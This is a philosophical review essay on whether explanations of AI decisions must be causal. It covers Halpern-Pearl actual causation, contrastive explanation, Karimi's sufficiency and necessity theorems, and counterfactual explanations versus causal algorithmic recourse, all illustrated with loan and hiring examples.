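Buijsman (2026) argues in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* that, strictly speaking, nothing inside a machine learning system causes anything. He grants that a computer running the system goes through a causal process, but he distinguishes the software from any one machine that runs it. If a chip fails, we say that the computer ran the program incorrectly, which makes sense only if the program is something other than what the computer did. He concludes that explainable AI is about an abstract mathematical function.

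Buijsman keeps counterfactuals in his account because outputs still depend on inputs. He follows several philosophers, including Reutlinger, Saatsi and Woodward himself, who have extended Woodward's account of explanation from causes to counterfactual dependence in general. Counterfactuals in pure mathematics can be impossible, such as two plus two equalling five, so he uses a theory that allows for impossible worlds to work out what would follow. For a trained network, we can usually find out what the output would have been by running the network on a different input.

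Buijsman's view works better for questions about how a network behaves in general than for questions about single decisions. Nora's rejection happened on a particular day on a particular computer. If a faulty chip had turned an acceptance into a rejection, the abstract function would not help explain the rejection.

Buijsman's view also has trouble accounting for the direction of explanation. Given the bank's formula, we can calculate an applicant's income from the score and savings as easily as the score from income and savings. Yet a low income explains a low score, but not the reverse. To account for this, Buijsman appeals to the link between the abstract system and the concrete machines that run it, so his non-causal explanations get their direction from a causal process.

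His example of an explanation based on training data is also hard to read as non-causal. Face recognition systems worked much worse on darker skin, which researchers traced to training data that consisted mainly of light-skinned faces. More representative data significantly reduced the gap. A mathematical function can't change, but by collecting more photographs, people changed which function the systems computed.

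### Can a program have reasons?

People usually explain one another's decisions by giving reasons, and some philosophers want to do the same for AI. Baum and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reason. A *normative reason* is a fact that counts for or against an action. A *motivating reason* is a consideration that someone acted on, whether or not it is true. If I eat spinach because I wrongly believe that it is a good source of iron, I have a motivating reason but not a normative one. To apply this to software, they drop the requirement that the decision-maker be aware of anything. A hiring system's motivating reasons are then the pieces of information that play a certain role in determining its output.

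In one hypothetical example, a manager named Herbert ranks an applicant, April, among the top three, but the hiring system leaves her out. Without knowing the system's reasons, Herbert can't tell whether he or the system is mistaken. The system may have detected a pattern he missed, that people with April's qualifications soon leave for better jobs.

An input counterfactual may not be enough for Herbert. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, and Herbert learns that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. This would be true whether the bribe counted against April directly, as a sign of bad character, or only cancelled the credit she would get for a Yale degree. Herbert might agree with one of these reasons and not the other.

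This is a good objection to giving people a single counterfactual, but more causal information would solve the problem. Herbert could delete Yale from the application and run it with and without the bribe. If the bribe still lowers April's ranking, it counts against her directly.

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli argues that explaining an AI decision in terms of beliefs and desires is often enough for judging whether it is justified. The explanation must track the system's behaviour, but it can be incomplete and unfaithful to how the network computes its answer. Zerilli draws on Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. For example, it is much easier to predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to win than by studying its circuits. We already accept such explanations from people,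 as when a judge says she gave a lenient sentence because she believes the offender is sorry.

Graff (2025) rejects both proposals in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*. He divides theories of reasons into two families. In the first, reasons depend on a decision-maker's causal or dispositional states. But having a motivating reason involves taking something to count in favour of an action, and Graff doesn't see how the states of a black-box model could amount to that. In the second, giving a reason means showing the decision in a good light from the decision-maker's own perspective. That requires a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs, and an explainer who can answer further questions about them. If Herbert asked why it matters that April might leave, an XAI tool couldn't provide an answer. Graff recommends causal explanations instead, and warns that talk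 of reasons may lead people to rely on AI too much.

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues that people who give reasons for a decision then regulate themselves to fit those reasons, and that AI explanation systems do not. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues defend the opposite view. Their first premise is that people rely on these systems because they perform well.

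Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that reasons have to be causes. Someone can have a good reason to do something and yet do it for a different reason, and the reason she acted on is the one that caused her to act. Similarly, April's lack of experience may be a good reason for hiring software to leave her out, even though the software actually left her out because of her postcode. Baum and colleagues want explanations to cite information that actually contributed to the output, not "confabulations", so what they call motivating reasons are causes.

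Zerilli's explanations look less causal, but they track a system's behaviour only if they are also right about new inputs. Suppose a hiring system's older applicants all had gaps in their CVs. "It wants people without gaps" and "it wants young people" would fit its past decisions equally well, but the second would be much harder for an employer to defend in court. Finding out which is right would require changing an applicant's age without changing the gaps.

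Normative reasons need not be causes, since a fact can count in favour of hiring April even if it never influenced anyone. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) point out in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people ask why an outcome is right as well as how it came about. Asking why a decision is right is the clearest case of a why-question that needs more than causes, because a list of causes can't show that the decision was right. But this question asks for a justification, and someone can answer it well without knowing what produced the decision. Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that information about reasons is difficult or even impossible to get from automated systems, which threatens the claim that people have a right to an explanation.

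Reasons for belief can also look non-causal. In *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks*, Yuan, Lim and Lu (2011) mention someone who says that it rained last night and, when asked why, answers that the grass is wet. Wet grass doesn't cause rain, but the question was about the speaker's belief, and seeing the wet grass did cause that. A fever doesn't cause an infection either, but a fever in a patient's record may cause a program to diagnose one. Citing the fever is therefore a causal explanation under a model of the system, though not under a model of the world.

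### When a correlation is enough

A softer objection is that explanations serve many purposes, some of which don't require causes. But explanations can serve different purposes and still all be causal. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, distinguishes explanations that expose a model's inner mechanisms, make an output understandable, support general expectations about the model, or justify its use in a social setting. All four types are broadly causal, because Yao separates them by where someone could intervene and treats causes as relationships that people can use to change things.

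In *XAI Handbook*, Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021) say that causality is "not indispensable". They define an explanation as a description of facts that helps a person understand something related to those facts. This definition is broad enough to include a clear chart of the company's past hiring decisions, which might interest Nora but wouldn't explain why it rejected her.

Yuan and colleagues add that in many fields people know only correlations, so a strict causal requirement would rule out explanation there. Correlations are certainly useful. Suppose Herbert learns that the hiring system gave weight to April's university, hobbies and postcode. Baum and colleagues suggest that he might recognise a historically Black university and a mostly Black neighbourhood, and become suspicious. That is enough to make him check whether the system gives similar ratings to candidates with otherwise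 similar profiles. But this check comes close to an intervention, and Herbert needs it to find out whether race made a difference. Similarly, an auditor who finds that a program rejects twice as many women as men may have good grounds for suspending it before anyone knows why.

In other accounts, the quality of an explanation depends on its audience. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) treats explanation as a matter of what people know in a given context, whereas causes exist whether or not anyone knows about them. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) lists at least five purposes of explanations, including winning acceptance for a system, justifying single decisions and exposing errors. It defines a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model. It also warns that "why did the system deny me credit" and "why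 am I not credit-worthy" are different questions.

An explanation must still describe the program accurately. The first fault Martens and colleagues list is unfaithfulness, and their example is an explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model doesn't use it. An applicant's goals may determine which causes she should hear about, but something the program ignored is not a cause, whatever her goals are.

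The blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* judges explanations by how much useful information they give someone making a decision. It calls it ironic that XAI often leaves out the probability that a prediction is correct. A doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis might well prefer that probability to a list of causes. But the probability would help her decide without explaining the diagnosis, so it is better evidence that people sometimes need something other than an explanation.

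### Diamonds and counterfactuals

A diamond is hard because each of its carbon atoms bonds to four others in a rigid lattice. If the same atoms formed flat sheets that slid over one another, they would be graphite, which is soft enough to write with. So the hardness depends counterfactually on the lattice, and the lattice explains why diamond is hard rather than soft. Yet many philosophers would say that the lattice *constitutes* the hardness rather than causing it, because being hard is just a matter of how atoms in that arrangement resist scratching, not a separate result that the lattice comes before and produces.

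Interventions alone don't reveal the difference, because when manufacturers turn graphite into diamond under high pressure, they change its lattice and bonds, and its hardness changes too. The usual remedy is to allow variables in the same causal model only if each can, at least in principle, be set separately. Someone can keep a grill's flame low whatever the gas level is, but nobody can make a diamond soft without changing its lattice or bonds.

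This example doesn't refute Lewis's claim about causal history, because he was writing about events and hardness is not an event. Nora's rejection is an event, but people also ask about lasting properties of AI systems, such as why a hiring program is biased. The program's weights explain its bias in roughly the way that the lattice explains the hardness, while the training data may have caused the weights and the bias together.

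The same ambiguity can arise in a single decision. Suppose the bank says it refused an applicant because her score was below 120. If "refused" just means having a score below 120, the score constitutes the refusal. If the program compares the score with 120 and then records a decision, which a clerk could still overrule, the score is a cause of the refusal. "With a score of 120, she would have been approved" is true in both cases, so we can't use that counterfactual to distinguish them.

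## Formal definitions and what has been proved about necessity

Proving anything about explanations, or writing a program that finds causes, requires an exact definition of "cause". The most influential definition in computer science comes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. It covers *actual causes*, which are the causes of a particular event, rather than whatever tends to cause events of that kind. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim, while "David got cancer because he smoked for 30 years" names an actual cause. An applicant who asks why a program refused her loan is also asking for an actual cause.

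### Two grounds for one refusal

Suppose a bank handles loan applications in two steps. A fraud screen refuses every application with a fraud flag. The rest go to a credit check, which refuses anyone with a poor credit record. Maya's application has a fraud flag, and her credit record is also poor. The fraud screen refuses her, so the credit check never runs.

The flag fails the *but-for* test that lawyers use, even though it seems obvious that it caused the refusal. Under this test, A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Without the flag, Maya would have reached the credit check and been refused there anyway. Her poor record fails the test as well. Philosophers call this problem preemption and usually discuss it with a story about two children who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters the bottle, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later.

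Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a version of the definition that handles such cases. Take a causal model and the outside conditions that actually held, and let X be one variable or several. Then X = x is an actual cause of an event if it meets three conditions:

1. X did have the value x, and the event did happen.
2. There are other variables (possibly none) such that, if someone had set X to a different value and held those others at their actual values, the event would not have happened.
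3. X contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

A model of the bank's pipeline needs three equations, in which 1 means yes and 0 means no:

- fraud refusal = flag
- credit refusal = poor record × (1 − fraud refusal)
- refused = 1 if either kind of refusal is 1, and otherwise 0

We can now compute what various changes would have done to Maya's application.

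| Change | Fraud refusal | Credit refusal | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove the flag | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the flag, hold credit refusal at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Give her a good record | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove the flag and give her a good record | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The flag meets condition 2. The credit check did not in fact refuse Maya, so we may hold the credit refusal at 0, and removing the flag then gets her the loan. Her poor record does not meet the condition. Changing the record alone would lead to an approval only if we held the fraud refusal at 0, but its actual value was 1. Changing the flag and the record together also leads to an approval, but condition 3 rules out the pair because changing the flag is enough by itself. So the flag caused the refusal, and the credit record was not part of a cause.

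An input counterfactual gives Maya a different answer. The program's inputs are the flag and the record, and the smallest change that would get her the loan alters both. "You would have been approved with no flag and a good credit record" is true and useful to her, but it suggests that her record contributed to a decision that was made without checking it.

Halpern and Pass (2025) point out in *Causality Without Causal Models* that holding variables at their actual values has uses beyond getting the right answer about Suzy and Billy, though they admit that it looks ad hoc at first. For example, suppose gender affects a loan decision in two ways, through salary and through how reliable the lender thinks men and women are. We can isolate the effect through salary by changing the applicant's gender while holding the lender's opinion of her reliability fixed.

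### Why the steps inside matter

A second bank runs both checks on every application and refuses if either fails. Given the same flag and record, the two banks always make the same decision. But at the second bank the credit check also refused Maya, so we can't hold the credit refusal at 0, and the flag by itself is no longer a cause. The flag and the poor record together are the cause, and each is only part of it.

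So nobody can find the actual cause of Maya's refusal just by submitting altered applications and reading the decisions, because both banks would give the same results. Halpern makes a similar point about the bottle. If the model has variables only for who threw and whether the bottle broke, Suzy and Billy play the same role, so the modeller has to add variables for whose rock hit it.

This limits what the clerk from the first bank could learn by re-entering applications. She could get the missing fact without equations, from a log entry such as "fraud screen: refused; credit check: not run". Halpern defines causes only relative to a causal model, but people can often find out what caused a particular event from much less than that.

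Beckers gives an example in which changing the relevant input does not change the outcome. A company hires a candidate only if neither Billy nor Cindy rejects them. Billy rejects religious people and Cindy rejects everyone else, so nobody is hired, whatever their religion. Yet if Billy rejects a religious candidate, her religion is an actual cause of the rejection, because if we hold fixed that Cindy did not reject her, she would have been hired had she not been religious. If two components of a hiring program behaved like Billy and Cindy, an auditor who changed only the candidate's religion and watched the output would wrongly conclude that religion did not cause the rejection.

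Beckers reaches this conclusion with his own definition of an actual cause, but Halpern's definition leads to the same one. The two definitions give different results for the bank that runs both checks. For Beckers, roughly, a cause is part of a minimal set of facts that guaranteed the outcome, and some other value of the cause would not have guaranteed it. The flag guaranteed a refusal by itself, and so did the poor record, so each is a cause on its own.

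No theorem proves which definition of actual causation is correct. Halpern would have liked to prove that some version of his is, but he knows of no convincing way to argue for that, so he settles for showing that a definition is useful. He does prove that anything that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition, and that the 2015 version is the strictest. Structural equations may not contain enough information to determine which definition is correct. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) found that the definition of the time did not always match people's judgments, and concluded that there must be more to causality than structural equations. He therefore added information about what normally happens.

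### What the listener already knows

Whether a cause explains an event depends on what the listener already knows. Years of work in asbestos manufacturing may have caused Mr Johansson's lung cancer, but citing that work explains nothing to someone who already knew about it and still wonders why he fell ill. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl therefore define an explanation relative to the listener's knowledge, which they represent as the set of situations she considers possible.

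In the version that Halpern and Pass use, X = x explains an event to a listener if:

1. in every situation she considers possible where X = x and the event both hold, at least part of X = x belongs to an actual cause of the event;
2. in every situation she considers possible, setting X to x would bring about the event;
3. X contains nothing superfluous;
4. she considers it possible that X = x and the event both hold.

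The explanation is *nontrivial* if she also thinks the event might have happened without X = x, so that she learns something from it.

Suppose Maya knows how the pipeline works and that the bank refused her, but doesn't know whether she had a fraud flag, a poor credit record or both. "You had a fraud flag" is then a nontrivial explanation. A flag would be enough for a refusal in all three situations, and it is a cause wherever she has one. A poor record would also be enough in all three, but "You had a poor credit record" fails the first condition because she might have had both, and then the record isn't part of the cause.

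If the bank had already told her about the flag, mentioning it again would be trivial, and mentioning her record would still not explain the refusal. By this definition, the bank would have nothing left to tell her. Yet she most needs to hear about her record, since otherwise she may clear up the flag, apply again and be refused again. The definition works well for someone who wants to know what happened, but it doesn't cover everything an applicant might want from an explanation.

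Most applicants don't know how the pipeline works. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) allows for this by letting the listener be unsure which causal model is true. In its example, lightning struck a dry forest and someone also dropped a match. If the listener thinks either was enough to start the fire, each of them explains it. If the listener thinks both were needed, only the two together explain it, because one alone would not have guaranteed a fire.

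Under this definition, an explainer must name the right cause, have an idea of what the listener considers possible, and know what would have happened in situations that never arose. A bank can find out what would have happened by running its program on other applications, but people who explain forest fires have to rely on what they know about forests.

### Miller's "rather than" and "but"

Miller adds a foil to Halpern and Pearl's definitions by formalizing Lipton's Difference Condition. He distinguishes two sorts of question. *Counterfactual* questions are about why the fact occurred rather than a foil that didn't. *Bi-factual* questions are about why one thing happened in this case but something else happened in another actual case.

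The answer to a "rather than" question must give two different values for each variable it includes, such as "four wings instead of two". The actual value must be part of an actual cause of the fact, and the other value must be part of a cause of the foil in some hypothetical situation that the model allows. The answer must include as many variables as these requirements permit. In an example table of arthropods, a bee has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings. They have the same number of legs and eyes, so only the stinger and the wings can explain why the program chose bee rather than fly.

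Miller uses this example to support his claim that the explainer needn't know all the causes. Someone who knows only that the animal has four wings can still give a satisfactory answer, that a fly would have two. That is only partly right, because the program in his example outputs "unknown" for any combination that isn't in the table, so it would not classify a bee with two wings and a stinger as a fly. The answer about wings gives a real difference, but only half of what would have to change for the program to output "fly".

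Under the formal definition, the flag is again the answer in Maya's case. Having no flag would have been part of a cause of an approval if her record had been good, so "a flag instead of no flag" qualifies as an answer to why the bank refused her rather than approving her. Her record doesn't qualify because it wasn't part of any actual cause of the refusal.

This creates a problem for one of Miller's theorems, which is intended to show that switching all the contrastive causes to their alternative values makes the foil true. If we switch off Maya's flag, and the fraud screen's refusal along with it, the credit check still refuses her. The theorem holds only if we count the refusal as a cause of itself and switch that as well, which makes the theorem trivial. In the proof, Miller wrongly assumes that anything else that would have to change is another contrastive cause, even though it may not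 have helped to cause the fact.

McDonnell (2023), in *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, discusses a loan program with a similar structure and reaches a different conclusion. The bank tells an applicant that his employment contract is too short, but not that the program, which learned from biased data, would have refused him anyway because of his ethnicity. McDonnell argues that the short contract can't be the whole answer to "Why was he rejected rather than accepted?", because a longer contract would not have got him accepted. A good answer has to mention both grounds, which would expose the discrimination.

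Miller's definition gives Maya one ground for the bank's refusal, while McDonnell's reasoning would give her two. The two accounts could agree if the foil were more specific. McDonnell notes that Suzy's throw, in his version of the example, explains why the window broke exactly when it did rather than a fraction of a second later. Likewise, Maya's flag explains why the bank refused her at the fraud screen rather than at the credit check. When the foil is simply approval, McDonnell's answer seems better, because a bank that mentioned only the flag would leave her wrongly thinking it was the only obstacle to a loan.

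Bi-factual questions are easier in one respect, because both cases actually happened and neither has to be imagined. Miller cites a study in which intensive care doctors wanted to compare a patient with earlier patients who had similar symptoms but perhaps a different diagnosis. His definition also covers comparisons between two versions of a program. If the bank refused Maya in June but approved an identical application in March, its developers may have changed a rule in between. An input counterfactual can't give this explanation, because it holds the program fixed.

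All of these definitions, including Miller's, start from a causal model that the explainer already has. For the arthropod program, this model describes only the program. A real spider is a spider because of its genes, but the program classifies by the number of legs and other visible features, so in the model those features cause the label. Miller says a model of the real causes might explain more, but he doesn't require one.

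### Karimi's two theorems

These definitions assume a causal model, so they can't prove that one is necessary. Karimi tries to prove that it is. He reduces explainable AI to six questions. Two are about data, namely what explains its distribution and which underlying factors generated it. Two more are about how the AI system turns inputs into outputs and how its internal mechanisms work. The last two are about why the system made a particular decision and why it would have decided differently if the input had been different.

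He calls an answer accurate and complete if it "coincides exactly" with what the true causal model predicts. By his *sufficiency theorem*, full access to the true model is enough to answer all six questions, provided the model has well-defined exogenous variables, no causal loops and no unmeasured common causes. The proof is straightforward. The equations and the probabilities of the exogenous variables determine how likely any observation is and what any intervention would do, and the three steps of abduction, action and prediction give the counterfactuals.

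Under the *necessity theorem*, a rival model gives a wrong or incomplete answer to at least one of the six questions if it differs from the true model in even one equation or in the probabilities of the outside conditions. Karimi assumes that any two different models differ in their answers to at least one of these questions. In the proof, let $M$ be the true model, $M'$ a rival, and $Q_i(M)$ the answer to question $i$ according to $M$.

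- Definition: $M'$ answers question $i$ correctly if and only if $Q_i(M') = Q_i(M)$.
- Assumption: if $M' \neq M$, then $Q_i(M') \neq Q_i(M)$ for at least one $i$.
- Theorem: if $M' \neq M$, then $M'$ answers at least one question incorrectly.

The theorem only restates the assumption, replacing "gives a different answer from the true model" with "answers incorrectly". It is valid, but it can't persuade anyone who doubts the assumption or thinks a good explanation can fall short of the true model's full answer.

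The assumption is also stronger than it looks. Suppose a hidden fair coin decides which applications get a second look. In one model, an application gets a second look if the coin lands heads, and in another, if it lands tails. The models have different equations but give the same probabilities and the same counterfactuals about applications. To keep the theorem, Karimi would have to exclude such pairs or count them as the same model.

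### Necessary for which question?

Even if we grant the assumption, the theorem implies only that a wrong model fails on at least one of the six questions, which may not be the one someone asked.

Suppose the fraud screen flagged Maya because her address was wrong. Here are two models of the world that could explain her poor credit record:

- In the first, she missed some payments.
- In the second, she has never missed a payment. The wrong address led the credit bureau to file a stranger's debts under her name, and it will remove them once she corrects the address.

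Under both models, removing the flag and giving Maya a good record would flip the program's decision, so someone who believed the wrong model could still say correctly what would flip it. But what Maya should do depends on which model is right. If she missed payments, she has to correct her address and repair her credit, whereas if the bureau mixed her up with a stranger, correcting the address is enough.

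So an explanation of what the program would have done differently doesn't require the true model of the world, while recourse requires only the part that connects the address to the credit record. For example, an adviser doesn't need to know why Maya missed payments to tell her that the bureau made no mistake. Karimi's six questions obscure this difference because he groups "How can I change my loan rejection?" with questions about what the program would do with another input.

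A second gap concerns who the theorem is about. It compares the true model with rival models, and an explainer may have no model at all. Karimi's longer proof in the appendix tries to cover this case by arguing that without causal information we have only observed data, which can't tell us what causes what. He gives the example of two correlated variables, X and Y. Perhaps X affects Y by way of Z, or perhaps Z affects both. (His third possibility, that X and Y both affect Z, would not normally make X and Y correlated unless someone had selected the data by Z.)

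Karimi is right that observed data alone often can't settle such questions. But he wrongly infers that someone who lacks the true causal model lacks all causal information. The clerk who re-enters applications has causal information without having a model. Karimi worries that a hidden common cause might distort the relationship between a program's inputs and its outputs, but if the clerk can run the program, she can rule that out by choosing the inputs herself.

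The sufficiency theorem also has a gap. The true model lets us compute every counterfactual about Maya's refusal, but as we have seen, people who agree on all of them can still disagree about whether to cite the flag alone or the flag and the record. Karimi says we answer why the system made a decision by tracing the causal pathways from the input to the output, but this leaves open which pathways to mention, and to whom.

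### An ideal, like the best possible classifier

Karimi anticipates the complaint that his theorems are true by definition. He replies that they set out an ideal, which he compares to the *Bayes optimal classifier*, the classifier with the lowest achievable error rate on a given problem. Engineers almost never have this classifier, but it defines what they are trying to approximate. He thinks the true causal model likewise defines what explanations should aim for, and that every practical XAI method is an attempt to approximate it.

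This is a reasonable defence of having a standard. Without one, it is hard to say what makes one explanation tool more accurate than another, and Karimi is right that this has hurt the field. But the comparison with classifiers also shows why "necessary" is the wrong word. An explainer can be right about a particular decision without having the true model, just as an ordinary classifier can be right about a particular photograph without being the best possible classifier.

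The comparison is also weaker because we can measure how far a classifier falls short of the ideal by its extra errors, but Karimi has no similar measure of how much an error in a causal model damages the explanations people draw from it. He lists this among the open research questions. Perhaps a small mistake in one equation could ruin an important explanation, while a large one elsewhere made no difference.

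Karimi also doubts that anyone will often find the true model. Several causal models may fit the same data, some causes may go unmeasured, and the data required can grow exponentially with the number of variables. He therefore recommends partial models built from what people know about the subject. He accepts tools based on correlation, such as feature importance scores, for some purposes. He thinks how much causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on what the listener wants to do.

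### Causes without equations

Karimi also grants that structural causal models may not suit the way people think. The question "What if a reasonable person had acted differently?", for example, is hard to express as a change to a variable. Halpern and Pass offer a way around such limits by defining causes and explanations for any system in which statements about what would have happened are true or false, whether or not it has equations.

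On their definition, A caused B if A and B both happened, A contains nothing superfluous, and there is some true statement C such that B would have been false if A had been false and C still true. For Maya, A is "the application had a flag", B is "the bank refused it" and C is "the credit check did not refuse it". If there had been no flag, and the credit check still hadn't refused her, she would have got the loan.

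This definition doesn't refer to variables or equations, so we can combine it with other theories of counterfactuals. In Lewis's theory, for example, "if A had been false, B would have been false" means that, of the possible worlds where A is false, B is false in the ones most similar to ours. Halpern and Pass prove that within causal models their definition gives the same results as Halpern's, as long as C lists only the actual values of variables. They prove a similar result for systems of possible worlds that match a causal model, and then prove similar results for explanations.

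This lets people ask about causes that the older definition can't handle, such as a belief ("if Alice had believed that the vaccine was effective, she would have taken it") or a statement that one thing or another happened.

The definition also allows *backtracking* counterfactuals, which revise earlier events. In a causal model, an intervention changes only what comes after it, so setting Maya's credit record to "good" leaves her address wrong. But people often reason backwards. In the story where the wrong address caused both the flag and the poor record, we might think that if her record had been good, her address must have been right, so there would have been no flag and the bank would have approved her. On this reasoning, her record counts as a cause of the refusal, although the program never used it. Halpern and Pass get the same result for Billy, whose throw counts as a cause of the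 bottle shattering if neither child throws in the most similar world. To prevent this, we can require C to include the outside conditions, such as the wrong address.

The definition doesn't tell us how to choose C, and a bad choice makes every fact a cause of every other. Suppose the bank refused Maya on a Tuesday, and let C be "it was Tuesday or the bank approved her". C is true because it was Tuesday. If it had not been Tuesday and C had still been true, the bank must have approved her. By this reasoning, Tuesday caused the refusal, and so did every other fact about that day. Halpern and Pass avoid this by restricting which statements can serve as C. In a causal model, the list of variables largely sets that restriction. Without a causal model, somebody has to decide which facts we may hold fixed.

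The definition also leaves open which counterfactuals are true, and this can change the verdict even when C is a plain list of facts. Halpern and Pass imagine that Bob runs away from a ticking bomb that can be defused with a secret 100-digit code. By Halpern's older definition, running away is a cause of the explosion, because Bob could have prevented it by entering the right code. By the new one, whether running away is a cause depends on what he would have entered if he had stayed. If he didn't know the code, running away made no difference. That seems more sensible, although they admit that the older definition does better when the code has only one digit.

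Searches for input counterfactuals resemble the older definition because they look for an input that would have flipped the decision, however unlikely the applicant was to have had it. To find out what would probably have happened instead, we need to know about the applicant as well as the program.

Halpern and Pass therefore refute the strictest form of the model claim, that causes and explanations make no sense without an explicit causal model. Causal information is still needed, because someone must know what would have happened if things had been different. For a program, we can often find out by running it. But somebody has to know how credit bureaus work to say whether correcting Maya's address would also clear her credit record. An adviser who has seen many such mix-ups might well know the answer without being able to write down any equations.

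## Explaining a single decision through input changes and feature scores

The bank's refused applicant would have reached 120 with 10 more income, 5 more savings or smaller increases in both. A program that explains refusals has to choose one of these changes to report. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed reporting the one that stays closest to her actual data, and many later methods solve a version of this problem.

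### Searching for the nearest change

Training adjusts a network's weights, but the method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's data, $x'$ the altered data, $f(x')$ the program's output for the altered data, and $y'$ the output we want. The first term penalises missing that output, and the second penalises moving away from the applicant's real data. The search finds the best $x'$ for a given $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ and repeats until the output is close enough to the target. Because the search can get stuck on a poor answer, it is run from several random starting points and the best result is kept. The other results can be shown to the applicant as alternatives.

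The distance $d$ determines which features the explanation mentions. If we add up squared differences, the nearest change for our applicant is an income of 52 and savings of 34. Squared distance favours small changes to everything, so with 30 inputs the explanation might list all 30. Wachter and her co-authors recommend a different distance:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

$\text{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation, or how far a typical person is from the median on feature $k$. Minimizing this distance tends to change only a few features. Suppose a typical applicant is 20 away from the median income and 8 away from the median savings. Raising income by 10 then adds 10/20 = 0.5 to the distance, and raising savings by 5 adds 5/8 = 0.625, so the program reports income alone. If a typical applicant were 20 away from the median savings instead, raising savings would add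 only 5/20 = 0.25, and the program would report savings. The explanation is selective, as people's explanations are, but it selects features by how much applicants differ from each other, which may have little to do with what this applicant cares about or could change.

The choice of distance measure greatly affected the explanations for the network that predicted law students' grades. With plain squared differences, the search returned meaningless values for race, such as 0.3. After the researchers restricted race to its two possible values, it returned a grade average of 8.4 for a student who had 2.7. With the recommended distance, it changed only the entrance exam score and, for Black students, race. For one student to get an average predicted grade, the exam score had to rise from 28 to 33.5 and the student's race had to change to white. Nobody can act on a change of race, but the result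 reveals that the network used race. The results for white students never included race, although they came from the same network. Baron warned about this kind of omission.

None of this needs a model of the world, because all other variables stay constant by definition. Suppose a woman trusts a man because he is a Capricorn, and would not have trusted him if he had been a Leo. His star sign explains her trust, even though star signs have no effect on trustworthiness. Likewise, a low income can explain a program's refusal of a loan whether or not income affects repayment.

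That is a good defence of input counterfactuals as explanations of what a program did. But Wachter and her co-authors also want them to help people get a better result next time, and people who change one thing about their lives usually can't keep everything else constant.

### From explanation to advice

Suppose the applicant is told that an income of 60 would have been enough, gets a raise of 10 and applies again. Whether the raise is enough depends on how it affects her savings. If each extra unit of income changes savings by $k$, a raise of $r$ changes her score by $r+2kr$, so she needs a raise of $10/(1+2k)$.

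| Effect of each extra unit of income on savings | Score after a raise of 10 | Raise she needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 10 |
| Adds 0.5 | 130 | 5 |
| Removes 0.25 | 115 | 20 |
| Removes 0.5 | 110 | No raise is enough |

Savings might fall if, say, the better-paid job is in a more expensive city. The bank's program is identical in all four rows and gives the same answers to altered applications, so the clerk can't find out which row applies by re-entering applications. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* contains a similar cut-off for a lender that looks at income minus spending. If spending rises by as much as income does, no raise will get the person a loan.

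In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera therefore treat advice as an intervention. They look for the lowest-effort action that flips the decision once its effects on other features are included, and they calculate those effects by abduction, action and prediction. In their main example, a bank requires salary plus five times the account balance to total at least $225,000. An applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000. If nothing else changes, he needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people put 30% of their salary in the bank, a salary of $85,000 is enough, because his balance rises to $28,000. By their measure, this takes about half as much effort as adding $5,000 to the account.

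They also prove that, in general, acting on an input counterfactual is sure to produce the altered data only if the features the person changes don't affect any others. In our loan example, saving another 5 works in every row of the table, as long as savings don't affect income. An adviser can recommend it knowing only that causal fact and the bank's formula.

They then tried their method on a German credit dataset. For one 32-year-old man whom the program classified as risky, the nearest input counterfactual amounted to waiting six years. Their method's advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. Across 50 people, advice from input counterfactuals required 39% more effort on average than theirs with one type of program and 65% more with another. However, they fitted the causal equations to the data by linear regression and then used the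 same equations to predict what the advice would do, so the gains are real only if those equations are right.

Some actions also don't fit the usual definition of an intervention, which cuts a variable off from its causes. An applicant who borrows money from her family and puts it in her account will probably keep saving from her salary. In such cases, the method adds the new money to the balance the equation gives, instead of replacing the equation. Other features, such as a credit score, can change only through their causes, so the method never recommends changing them directly.

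Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera suggest calling the older methods "contrastive" rather than "counterfactual", since they ignore causal relations in the world. The suggestion is a little unfair, because "the program would have approved an income of 60" is a real counterfactual about the program.

### What anyone can promise

Usually nobody knows exactly how a raise would affect someone's savings. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proved that, without the true equations, no amount or type of data can in general guarantee that advice will work. The exception, again, is advice to change features that don't affect any others.

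The proof uses two causal models that no experiment can tell apart. In a simpler example, half of all people would save well in each of two jobs. Under the first model, anyone who saves well in one job would also save well in the other. Under the second, anyone who saves well in one would save badly in the other. If researchers assigned people to the jobs at random, half would save well in each job under both models. But the models give different predictions for an applicant who saves badly in her present job. If she changed jobs, she would still save badly under the first model, but would save well under the second. To know which model is right about her, we would have to observe her in both jobs at once.

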